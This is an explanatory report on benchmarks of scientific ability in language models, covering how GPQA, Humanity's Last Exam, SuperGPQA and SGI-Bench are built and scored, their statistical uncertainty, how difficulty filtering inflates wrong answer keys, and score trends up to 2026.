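# Benchmarks of general scientific ability in language models: coverage, saturation and contamination

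## What a science benchmark is and what its score means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The tasks, called items, in a science benchmark come from science, such as solving a physics problem, filling a gap in a simulation program or planning an experiment. A suite is several benchmarks reported together, often with one combined score. An evaluation toolkit is software that runs benchmarks on many models and scores the answers in a uniform way. When companies release a model, they publish its benchmark scores as percentages. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 documents from major developers. Some collections are presented as measures of "scientific general intelligence". Whether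 a percentage supports that claim depends on how it was produced, which is easiest to see with a single item.

### From question to score

GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. One example, from the *GPQA* page in the documentation for Inspect, an evaluation toolkit from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The test-taker must choose which energy difference would let a physicist clearly distinguish the two levels: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻¹¹, 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹ electronvolts. A state that lasts for a time τ has an energy uncertainty of roughly ħ/τ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. The shorter-lived state therefore has an uncertainty of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only the first option is larger.

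The Inspect toolkit sends the model a prompt made up of an instruction followed by a question. The instruction is to reply only with "ANSWER:" and one letter from A to D. The toolkit compares the letter in the reply with the answer key and gives the item 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The score is the average across all items. GPQA Diamond, the subset in Inspect's results table, has 198 items, so a model that answers 178 correctly scores 89.9%.

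A benchmark's average score counts a lucky guess the same as a correct derivation. Blind guessing scores 25% on questions with four options, so some designers add more options to lower that floor. The prompt also affects the score. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, describes in *why benchmarking is hard* how choices at every stage of the process can change the result, which makes any two published scores hard to compare. It ran one model 16 times, got an average that differed from scores published elsewhere, and attributed the difference to settings. It could not tell which settings were responsible, because the people who run benchmarks often do not report their prompt or their temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is).

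For open-ended questions that ask for a number, formula or name, the simplest scoring rule is exact match, which gives credit only when the final answer equals the reference answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact match and 40.7% used no other rule. Exact match can reject a correct answer written in a different form. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions, gives an example in which the reference answer is cos(π/n) / [2(1 + cos(π/n))] and the model wrote cot(π/n) / [2 cot(π/2n)]. The two are equal by a half-angle identity, but a comparison of characters would mark the model's answer wrong.

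For this reason, Phan and colleagues use a second language model, called a model judge, to make the comparison. The judge receives the question, the response and the reference answer. It copies out the final answer from the response, explains whether any difference from the reference is meaningful, and writes yes or no. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. This mostly limits the judge to comparing answers, which is probably wise, but it also means that an error in the reference answer makes the score wrong.

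Code has to be graded differently, because two correct programs rarely look alike. A unit test runs the submitted code on an input whose correct output the examiner knows, then checks the result. For example, a function that converts Celsius to kelvin should turn 100 into 373.15. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory introduced SGI-Bench in *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025). It has models fill in missing functions in scientific programs and runs five unit tests on each problem. Its strictest measure gives credit only if all five pass. Another counts how often the code runs without an error, which is a much weaker achievement because a simulation can do that and still produce a wrong number.

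A research plan or a written analysis has no single right answer, so graders use a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. The grader is often a language model, called a judge. In the research part of *FrontierScience* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level problems, each problem has a rubric worth ten points. The judge checks each criterion and must treat the rubric as correct, even where it seems wrong. *K-Bench* (2026) takes its tasks from real users of AI research agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as code or web search. Its judge applies general scales from 0 to 10 instead of a rubric for each problem. An 8 means that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits, and a 9 or 10 means that the work is publishable. The instructions also tell the judge not to count a plan to do an analysis as an analysis.

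The FrontierScience judge has almost no discretion, so the quality of the grade depends on the rubric's author. The K-Bench judge has a good deal of discretion, so readers have to trust its judgment. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* that model judges may favour answers that resemble their own. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used model judges and 13.0% used human raters. Their review stops at 2024, and the share using model judges is probably higher now that more tasks are open-ended.

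### How far luck moves a score

Someone could have written a different 198 questions of the same kind and difficulty, and the same model would have scored a little higher or lower on them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this precise by treating the questions as random draws from a large unseen pool. The quantity of interest is the model's average over the whole pool, and the score is an estimate of it. When every item earns 0 or 1, the standard error of the estimate, its typical distance from the true value, is

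√(s(1 − s)/n),

where s is the score and n the number of items. For a score of 90% on 198 items this gives √(0.9 × 0.1/198) ≈ 0.021, or about 2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% interval, which here runs from roughly 86% to 94%. One item is worth half a point, so the interval allows for about eight items either way. To halve it, the designers would need four times as many items.

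Now suppose a second model scores 93% on the same questions. If an analyst treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 2.8 points, nearly as large as the 3-point lead. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because models tend to find the same questions hard and much of the chance variation then cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of answers, the standard error falls to about 2.0 points. The lead is still below the usual threshold for statistical significance, which would be just under 4 points.

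Averaging scores over repeated runs of a benchmark reduces the randomness from the model's own answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from zero to one across the questions, even unlimited repetition removes only two thirds of the variance. The simple standard error formula can also understate the uncertainty when several questions share a passage or data table, because a model tends to get them right or wrong together. On one reading test, the corrected standard error was three times the simple one.

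Error bars usually treat a benchmark's questions as a random draw, but experts pick science questions by hand, and designers often throw out the ones that current models already answer. An error bar accounts for chance in the choice of questions and in the model's answers, but not for a wrong answer key or an unusual prompt. Readers still need at least an error bar, yet Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, a 2-point gap between scores is often small enough to be due to chance, even on a few thousand questions.

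### What "scientific general intelligence" means

Designers who want to test research ability as a whole have to decide what it consists of. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows*, from the Shanghai laboratory, defines scientific general intelligence (SGI) as an AI's ability to work through the whole repeating cycle of research on its own, as skilfully and across as wide a range of problems as a human scientist. It divides that cycle into deliberation, conception, action and perception, following an existing theory called the Practical Inquiry Model.

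A chemist whose batteries fade too quickly reads what others have found about fading and decides which findings to believe (deliberation). She then thinks of a new explanation and a way to test it (conception). She builds the cells and charges and discharges them for weeks (action), then works out what the curves mean (perception). After that, she very likely has to go back to the reading.

The definition of SGI requires autonomy, breadth and human-level skill together. It is one research group's proposal, and others draw the lines differently. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, grades autonomy on six levels, from 0, where the AI is an ordinary computing tool, to 5, where it finds important problems and pursues them without human intervention. He insists on reporting autonomy separately from capability, generality, reliability and the importance of the findings. Major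 findings can come from a level 3 system, which runs experiments on a question set by people, and the results of a level 5 system can be minor or wrong. A single threshold like SGI cannot capture that distinction. King also describes the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims for AI systems that can automate Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050 but leaves the process open.

*From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) describes three levels, the highest of which is the "Autonomous Scientific Partner", which carries out the whole discovery cycle with minimal human intervention. The paper's examples of this level include ChemCrow, a language model connected to specialist chemistry tools. King classifies ChemCrow as an agentic system, a category he separates from "AI Scientists", and describes its ability to revise its ideas as bounded. The same software can therefore be in the top class of one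 scheme but not another, even when there is no disagreement about what it does. A score on a benchmark built around SGI is evidence about SGI as the Shanghai laboratory defines it, and about rival notions only where they overlap with that definition.

### Coverage, saturation, contamination and construct validity

Coverage is the range of disciplines and kinds of scientific work that a benchmark or suite samples. Psychologists use the term "content validity" for whether a test's tasks represent all the important aspects of what is being tested. Benchmark items are often chosen for convenience instead. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of benchmarks took their items only from datasets that were easy to get. They give the example of a mathematics exam that uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy because students take it without calculators. A model's score on it would not predict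 how the model handles larger numbers.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. They also turn this idea into a numerical index. A spelling test is saturated when every pupil in the class gets 19 or 20 out of 20, because the teacher can no longer tell who spells best. If every pupil gets 6 or 7, the scores are just as close together but far from the maximum, which is called stagnation. Scores on a stagnant benchmark may spread out again when better models appear. Saturation is not always bad, since on a valid benchmark it means that the task is more or less solved.

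Contamination means that a model has already seen a benchmark's questions or answers, so a high score is weak evidence of what the model knows. This usually happens through training data, which developers gather from the web in enormous quantities and which can include benchmark questions. Ni and colleagues count the resulting inflated scores among the main problems of current benchmarks. Models with web access can also look up the questions during the test.

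Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A written exam on swimming strokes may rank candidates consistently and still be a poor guide to who can swim across a pool. In social science, a "construct" is a quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of language models. It also describes a test of validity, in which scores on benchmarks of the same ability should correlate strongly with each other and less strongly with scores on benchmarks of different abilities.

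Construct validity is the hardest of these properties to establish, and claims about scientific ability mostly depend on it. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any evidence for it. Phan and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their own exam, writing that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research autonomously.

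### From exam questions to research tasks

In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU, which put multiple-choice questions from dozens of school, university and professional subjects into one test. It replaced the older practice of testing one language skill at a time. As models improved, designers turned to harder questions, at graduate level in GPQA (2023) and at the edge of specialist knowledge in Humanity's Last Exam (January 2025). By then some had also begun to change the kind of task. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 190 evaluation datasets and describes a shift from static exams towards tests of process and discovery. SGI-Bench (December 2025) has tasks for separate stages of research. *FrontierScience* (January 2026) includes both research problems and olympiad-style ones, and *K-Bench* (August 2026) takes its tasks from real user requests.

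Several kinds of evidence now bear on whether a model can do science on its own, and they differ mainly in how much of the work people have already done for the model. In an exam, a person has chosen the question and knows the answer. Workflow tasks cover one stage of an investigation, such as a literature search or a lab protocol, and usually supply the materials. Problems from researchers' own work are messy and have a real purpose, but their answers are harder to grade. In agent trials, the model gets a whole research task and a set of tools, and must decide how to proceed. Completed research, such as a proof or a laboratory finding that other scientists can check, comes closest to showing that a model can do science, but it doesn't give a success rate because failed attempts are seldom published. Two other kinds of evidence help interpret the scores. Statistics on leaderboards, the public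 rankings of models, help separate real differences from noise, and exposure studies estimate how much of a model's score comes from having seen the questions before.

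## Exam questions across many disciplines

### How the main sets were made

Hendrycks and his colleagues had students collect the questions in MMLU from free online sources, mostly exam preparation material such as practice papers for university and professional tests. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version of Humanity's Last Exam published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports that leading models now answer more than 90% of MMLU questions correctly. Designers of later benchmarks mostly kept the exam format and sought harder questions.

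Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 four-option questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the designers then tested the questions on two groups of people. Experts who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes recognised in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than 30 minutes per question on average. Blind guessing would score 25%.

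The Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. Two experts independently reaching the reference answer is decent evidence that it is right. But this selection also means that the validators scored 100% on Diamond by construction. The experts' 65% was measured on the full set and is not a human baseline for Diamond, so a model that scores 70% on Diamond has not necessarily outperformed the experts.

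*SuperGPQA* (2025), from ByteDance and partner groups, was created because such tests cover few subjects. It has 26,529 multiple-choice questions in 285 graduate-level subfields, including parts of agriculture and light industry, with at least 50 per subfield. Experts chose the sources, preferably textbook problems with worked solutions. Students at leading Chinese universities then translated the questions, rewrote them as multiple choice and added wrong options, for an average of nearly ten options per question.

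The project at first let the students choose the sources as well, and it wasted a good part of its early funding on questions that experts judged too easy or unreliable. Some of the solutions published on exercise websites were also wrong, and leading models often gave the same wrong answers by the same steps, which suggests that the models had trained on those pages.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) collected new questions from academics. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship for anyone whose question they accepted. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed. Each question needed a short, checkable answer and a written solution. About 14% include an image that the model has to understand.

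Before anyone could submit a question, the organisers' software tested it on several leading models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question was text only. A question passed if every model got it wrong, except that one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. About 13,000 questions passed, from more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped to improve these and narrowed them to about 6,000, from which the organisers chose the 2,500 public questions. They also kept a private set to detect overfitting to the public one.

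### What difficulty filtering does to a score

Difficulty filtering means removing, before release, the questions that current models already answer correctly. It keeps a benchmark useful for longer but makes the launch scores hard to interpret. At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7% on HLE, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. All four had been used as filters, so their scores were bound to be close to zero. They scored above zero because their answers vary from run to run and because they can guess on multiple-choice questions. The organisers warn that small movements near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

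Models may have scored low at launch because the questions are hard, or only because the questions exposed weaknesses specific to the models in the filter. DeepSeek R1, which was not in the filter, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, hardly better than o1. The questions therefore seem to have been hard for models of that generation in general, although R1 is only one model and may well have shared some of o1's weaknesses.

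Filtering out questions that current models answer correctly also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose that contributors draft 1,000 questions, of which 950 have a correct reference answer and 50 a wrong one. Current models answer 80% of the 950 correctly, so the designers drop 760 and keep 190. The other 50 stay in because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, which makes the questions look difficult. Wrong reference answers now make up 21% of the remaining 240 questions, up from 5% of the draft. The models used for filtering score about zero on this final set, and a model that knew every true answer would score only 79%.

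In general, if a fraction e of the drafts has a wrong reference answer and the models solve a fraction p of the sound ones, the fraction of wrong answers after filtering is

e / [e + (1 − e)(1 − p)].

The share of questions with wrong answers rises as models improve. In the example, it reaches 34% if models solve 90% of the sound questions instead of 80%. The formula slightly overestimates this share, because a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the question's author and the designers then drop the question.

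About 19% of contributors' attempts at HLE questions got past the models, though one question could account for several attempts because contributors could rework it and try again. By the same reasoning, an error rate of only 3% among all attempts would have become about 16% among those that passed. Human review should then have lowered the rate, but according to the original preprint by Phan and colleagues, reviewers did not have to check a solution's full accuracy if that would take more than five minutes.

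The rule for GPQA Diamond has the opposite effect, because a question with a wrong reference answer gets in only if two experts make the same mistake. *SuperGPQA* removed easy questions, but it treated a question as suspect when several models chose the same wrong option, which would have helped the question get into HLE. Experts then reworked the suspect questions with full web access, spending more than 30 minutes on each.

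### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the chemistry and biology questions in HLE and found that about 29% had answers that were incorrect or misleading when judged against the published literature (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and gave oganesson as the answer. FutureHouse objected that people have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, that it would probably be a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. It believed that requiring questions that the models got wrong had encouraged trick questions, and it released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

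The organisers replied in the *Nature* paper that they had paid students from leading American universities to solve 200 questions in full, revised the set, and repeated the exercise with another 200. From the second round, their final estimate of what they call expert disagreement was 15.4%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 20% because the sample was small. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was 18%. It rose to 25% when they counted a question as flawed if even one reviewer dissented, which they believed was FutureHouse's method.

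The two sides roughly agree on how often a single expert will object to an answer, but disagree about how much one objection should count. The organisers say that several reviewers are necessary because one of them may know of a decades-old paper that settles the matter, which seems right. They also defend answers that come from a contributor's own experiments and that outsiders may not find in the literature. This defence is less convincing for a test, because a model that correctly reports what is published would be marked wrong, and nobody but the contributor can easily tell whether that mark is right.

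In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation separately, several models attempted each question eight times as a cross-check, and another group of experts then made the decisions. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. In one repaired question, the reference answer had placed the damage that paralysed an eye-movement nerve in the wrong part of the brainstem.

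More than 668 of the questions work, because some of the repairs changed only the explanation, which has no effect on a model's score. The results suggest that roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had changes to their wording or answer. GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% on those questions and from 33% to 43% on the whole text-only set. A 38-point gain on part of the set would raise the total by 10 points if that part were about a quarter of the whole, and the other models' results give similar fractions. This estimate is above the organisers' 15%, but it includes corrections to notation, which don't necessarily mean the answer was wrong.

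GPT-5.2 also did better on the repaired questions (52%) than on the corrected set as a whole (43%). Difficulty filtering would produce this pattern, because it keeps easy questions with wrong answer keys as readily as hard questions with correct ones. Another possible explanation is that models proposed some of the repairs, which may have shifted a few answers towards what models tend to say, although experts made the final choice. The project comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those tested.

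The corrections raised every score by roughly 8 to 12 points but did not change the ranking of the seven models, from Gemini 3 Pro at the top to Grok 4.1 at the bottom. The organisers had reported that models gave wrong answers to HLE questions with high confidence, but some of this apparent overconfidence was confidence in correct answers that had been marked wrong because of errors in the reference answers. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28.

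The flaws also differ by subject. Among the questions that failed the first check, more than 92% of the mathematics and biology questions were properly worded, but well over a third had a wrong answer. In physics, only 30% were properly worded, and the experts could not decide about most of the rest. HLE averages for different subjects therefore contain different amounts of error.

### Subjects and the overall average

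Results tables usually give a single average score for each of these sets. This weights each subject by its share of the questions, and nobody chose those shares to reflect the subjects' importance to science.

| Set | Questions | Breadth | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | three sciences | biology, physics and chemistry only |
| *SuperGPQA* | 26,529 | 13 disciplines, 285 subfields | science 37%, engineering 30%, medicine 10%, the other ten disciplines 23% |
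| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | more than 100 subjects in eight groups | mathematics 41%, biology and medicine 11%, computer science 10%, physics 9%, chemistry 7%, engineering 4%, humanities and other subjects 18% |

HLE is the clearest case, because its organisers deliberately emphasised mathematics. If model A scored 60% in mathematics and 40% in each of the other seven groups, its average would be 48.2%. If model B scored 40% in mathematics and 50% in each of the others, its average would be 45.9%, so it would rank below A despite being better at physics, chemistry, biology and engineering. With equal weight for the eight groups, B would lead by 48.8% to 42.5%. A ten-point gain in mathematics raises the overall score by about four points, compared with less than one for the same gain in chemistry. Many testers run only the text-only questions, where mathematics has even more weight, with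 976 of 2,158 questions (45%) according to *ReThinker* (2026).

*SuperGPQA* covers neglected subjects, as intended, but they barely affect its headline score. Agriculture has 485 questions, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose less than two points overall. The designers had gathered a similar number of reference books for each subfield, and the imbalance between subjects emerged as they collected and checked the questions. The imbalance also gives models that calculate well a considerable advantage in the average, because two thirds of the science questions require calculation, compared with 3% of those in medicine.

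Performance on the neglected subjects shows up only in the separate subfield scores, which are noisy. For a subfield with 50 questions and a true score near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about 14 points either way. *SuperGPQA* ranks the top five models in each of its 285 subfields, but much of the order in the smaller ones is probably due to chance.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out in November 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. By spring 2026 the best results on the Diamond subset were 94.4% for GPT-5.4 Pro, 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 94.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*. These scores differ by less than half a question, so the subset no longer separates the top models.

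Differences in GPQA scores may now have little to do with scientific ability. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has safety rules that block some questions in sensitive scientific areas, and testers can choose to pass those questions to the older Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI did so and got 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a score that reflects both models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score was about 56% when refusals were counted as failures. This lower score mainly reflects Anthropic's safety policy. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded the switch to the older model in about 8% of tasks across its whole index, mostly on science questions from sets such as GPQA and HLE.

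*SuperGPQA*'s best score at launch, in February 2025, was 61.82%, by DeepSeek R1. HLE began much lower and has climbed quickly. Phan and colleagues thought in January 2025 that models might pass 50% by the end of that year. That was slightly too early for models working without tools: Zhai and colleagues measured 40% for Gemini 3 Pro on the text-only questions. By June 2026 several models had passed 50%, as the scores collected by R&D World (2026) show:

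| Model | HLE without tools | HLE with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |

Taking the exam with tools is a different test from taking it without them. According to Hugo Bowne's page on the exam, Mythos Preview could search the web, fetch web pages and run code, but sites known to discuss the questions were blocked. Tools added 11 points to GPT-5.5's score but only 5.5 to Mythos 5's, plausibly because the stronger model could already recall much of what the weaker one had to look up. Comparing one model's score with tools to another's without them is not meaningful. For example, GPT-5.5 with tools would appear to beat Opus 4.8 without them.

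In August 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first on HLE at 55.5%, again with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, and Claude Opus 5 second at 54.9%. The choice of questions alone could shift either score by about two points in either direction, so the two models are tied. If the organisers' own figure of 15.4% is the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key, the practical ceiling is about 85%, and the best models are about 30 points below it rather than 45 points below 100%. The organisers expected this and planned HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting and extending, which has since launched according to Wikipedia's article on the exam.

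Developers have also started to lead their announcements with other tests. The opening summary of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for an autumn 2026 model, gives scores for FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems) and for tests of abstract reasoning and computer security. It mentions neither GPQA nor HLE, presumably because another score of 94% would not have impressed readers.

### What an exam can show

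One of the HLE sample questions in the *Nature* paper describes a small bone near a hummingbird's tail and asks how many paired tendons it supports. A model that doesn't know the answer may still be able to do biology, since an ornithologist who needed the number would look it up or dissect a bird. HLE's guidelines explicitly allow questions about highly specific facts, including trivia, so a low score is weaker evidence that a model could not do research.

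The other question shows a chain of reactions that turns one molecule into another and asks for the type of each step. This takes real chemical reasoning, because the answer depends on how the electrons move as each ring closes. But the reasoning is narrow, because the test-taker is told that there are three steps, and that the first two close rings in one way and the third in another. The test-taker only has to fill in details that somebody already knows.

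A model that answers thousands of such questions has more scientific knowledge than any one person and can carry out multi-step derivations when the problem is well posed. Both are substantial abilities that research uses. But the rules that make the questions easy to grade also exclude most of the other work of research. HLE prohibits open-ended questions and requires a single short answer that specialists accept. The chemists who first worked out that chain of reactions had no such answer to aim for. They had to suspect that the molecule formed this way, devise an experiment that could prove them wrong, and interpret a yield that is only 23% in the exam's diagram.

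## Tests that follow the steps of scientific work

SGI-Bench, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released in December 2025, uses tasks that resemble the stages of a research project instead of exam questions. Its designers argue that MMLU and SuperGPQA mainly test knowledge, and that HLE, though harder, still tests parts of an investigation in isolation. They divide scientific inquiry into four parts and include tasks for each. They also combine the results into an SGI-Score, which they present as a measure of a model's overall research capability.

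### Five sets of tasks

Deliberation, conception and perception each have one set of tasks. Action has two, one for experiments on a computer ("dry") and one for experiments at the laboratory bench ("wet").

| Task set | Part of inquiry | Items | What the model receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | deliberation | 318 | background, constraints, any data, a precise question | a short answer, often a number, with the steps that led to it |
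| Idea generation | conception | 315 | earlier work, its limitations, the goal | a research plan in six parts |
| Dry experiment | action | 271 | a Python program with some functions blanked out | the missing functions |
| Wet experiment | action | 68 | background and a list of permitted laboratory actions | an ordered protocol with reagents and settings |
| Experimental reasoning | perception | 291 | several images and a question with at least ten options | a choice and the reasoning for it |

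The 1,263 items cover ten disciplines: astronomy, chemistry, earth science, energy, information science, life science, materials science, mathematics, neuroscience and physics. The wet experiments come from only some of these, such as biology and chemistry.

*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* takes its topics from 125 big scientific questions published in *Science* and from discussions with experts, and covers 75 research directions. The link to the 125 questions is loose because most items need a reference answer, which has to come from existing work.

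Experts supplied texts and figures from their fields, along with a few sample questions. More than 100 people with master's or doctoral degrees then wrote the items. For each item, one person drafted a difficult question and at least one other refined it, and they had to record which paragraph of the source it came from. The experts reviewed questions as they arrived and sent back any with little scientific value, such as a question about an experimental set-up too peculiar to apply elsewhere.

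The designers then cleaned the items in three rounds. They first used simple rules to remove malformed items, such as a protocol containing an action that was not on the permitted list. Next, they used language models to check for errors of meaning and logic. Finally, the scientists who had supplied the material removed questions that were incomplete or had more than one right answer. The designers also ran all the code for the dry experiments.

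The last step was to filter the items by difficulty. Six strong models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, attempted each item with web search and extended reasoning switched on, and the designers removed every item that four or more of them solved. This rule is less strict than the one for HLE, where every model usually had to fail a question for it to be included. But because at most three of the six models solved any remaining item, their average score on the final set could not exceed 50% in that trial, however easy the original tasks were. It is unclear how the rule could apply to idea generation, where no answer is simply correct.

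The same models later scored between 13% and 15% on deep research, so far below the cap that the filter probably doesn't fully explain the low scores. The designers describe the filter but don't report how many items it removed, so it is unclear how hard the tasks were before filtering.

### Questions about papers and images

A deep research item asks for a specific fact or quantity that a scientist might look for in a literature review, and it specifies the unit and the number of decimal places. The main score is exact match, so an answer of 0.47 earns nothing if the reference is 0.48. A second measure, step-level accuracy, gives partial credit. A model judge compares the model's steps with a reference solution, and the score is

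step-level accuracy = correct steps / all steps.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest exact-match score, 18.48%, and many other models scored between 8% and 16%. Step-level accuracy was much higher, above 50% for several systems and around 65% for the best. The designers conclude that models reason well locally but lose coherence over a long chain. That may be so, but independent errors at each step would produce much the same gap. A model that gets each step right 65% of the time would get all the steps of a four-step solution right only 18% of the time.

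The designers also tested agents that could search the web, but the best of these scored no higher on exact match than the best offline models. Questions about datasets and the properties of materials or molecules were the hardest, probably because the numbers are scattered across many papers. Scores were somewhat higher on questions about experiments.

Some of the conclusions rest on very small differences. The designers note that Grok 4 did worse than the older Grok 3 and suggest that large-scale training may have caused it to lose specialised knowledge. On exact match, Grok 4 scored 13.31% and Grok 3 scored 13.52%, a gap smaller than one question out of 318.

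The experimental reasoning items use microscope and telescope images, charts, simulation output, diagrams and photographs of laboratory work. Each item has at least ten options, so blind guessing scores 10% at most. Gemini 3 Pro scored 41.92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.24%, a difference of two items. Models did worst at comparing several images, and better at reading a pattern off one image or inferring a cause.

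The models' accuracy was highest in astronomy and lowest in materials, life and earth science. But the 291 items cover ten disciplines, an average of about 29 each. With 29 items and 40% accuracy, the 95% interval for a single model is about 18 points either way, so a difference between disciplines would mean little unless it held across many models.

A model judge also marks the reasoning from 0 to 10 against a reference explanation. The best model averaged the equivalent of 71 out of 100. Because these marks are higher than the accuracy scores, the designers infer that wrong answers often come with partly sound reasoning. The comparison is shaky, because an average mark of 7 out of 10 and a success rate of 42% measure different things.

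### Programs with missing functions

For the dry experiments, the designers keep each missing function's name, inputs and description, so the model only has to work out the calculation. Five tests check each problem, and the designers report

PassAll@k = problems with at least k of the five tests passed / all problems.

The SGI-Score uses the strictest version, PassAll@5, which requires a program to pass all five tests. If a program passed each test with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it would pass all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, but would pass at least one almost every time. The choice of k, the number of tests a program must pass, should therefore matter a great deal.

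Requiring a model to pass all five tests on a problem, rather than at least one, made little difference for Gemini 3 Pro. It had the best PassAll@5, at 36.64%, and its PassAll@1 was only 41.98%. It failed every test on 58% of the problems, passed every test on 37%, and had mixed results on 5%. The tests are clearly not independent, presumably because a function with the wrong formula gives wrong results on almost any data. The designers say the gap between the two measures shows that models often get part of the logic right. The gap is too small to support that for Gemini 3 Pro. The explanation fits GPT-5.2 Pro better, since its score fell from 39.48% on PassAll@1 to 28.04% on PassAll@5.

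Gemini 3 Pro's code ran without an error 98.85% of the time, so very few of its failures were crashes. Models had the most trouble with numerical calculations and simulations, where a small error in method can spoil the result. In one problem from gravitational-wave astronomy, the program had to find a cosmic distance χ by adding up many small contributions, then use it to calculate a volume. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 both wrote programs that ran, but o4-mini got the volume wrong because it used a crude running sum with steps that were too coarse. GPT-4.1 called a standard routine that adjusts the steps to keep the error small. Each slice of the volume is proportional to χ², so a distance 5% too large makes the slice about 10% too large.

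Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash have identical results for the share of code that ran (44.65%) and for PassAll@1 (24.72%). This could be chance, but a technical fault that affected both models or a mistake in the table seems more likely. If so, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score is too low.

### Laboratory protocols on paper

The wet experiment score is the average of two measures. Parameter accuracy is the share of reagents, concentrations, volumes and other settings that match the reference protocol. Sequence similarity concerns the order of the actions. The scoring looks at every pair of actions and counts the discordant ones, meaning pairs that the model has put in the opposite order to the reference. For n actions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

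sequence similarity = 1 − discordant pairs / [n(n − 1)/2].

Suppose the reference protocol has five steps: grow cells, add a drug, wait a day, add a dye that marks dead cells, and count the marked cells. A model puts the counting straight after the drug. The count now comes before both the wait and the dye, so two of the ten pairs of steps are in the wrong order and the score is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The score is high even though the experiment would be useless, since the drug has had no time to act and there are no marked cells to count. The formula treats all pairs alike, so a harmless swap lowers the score as much as one that ruins the experiment.

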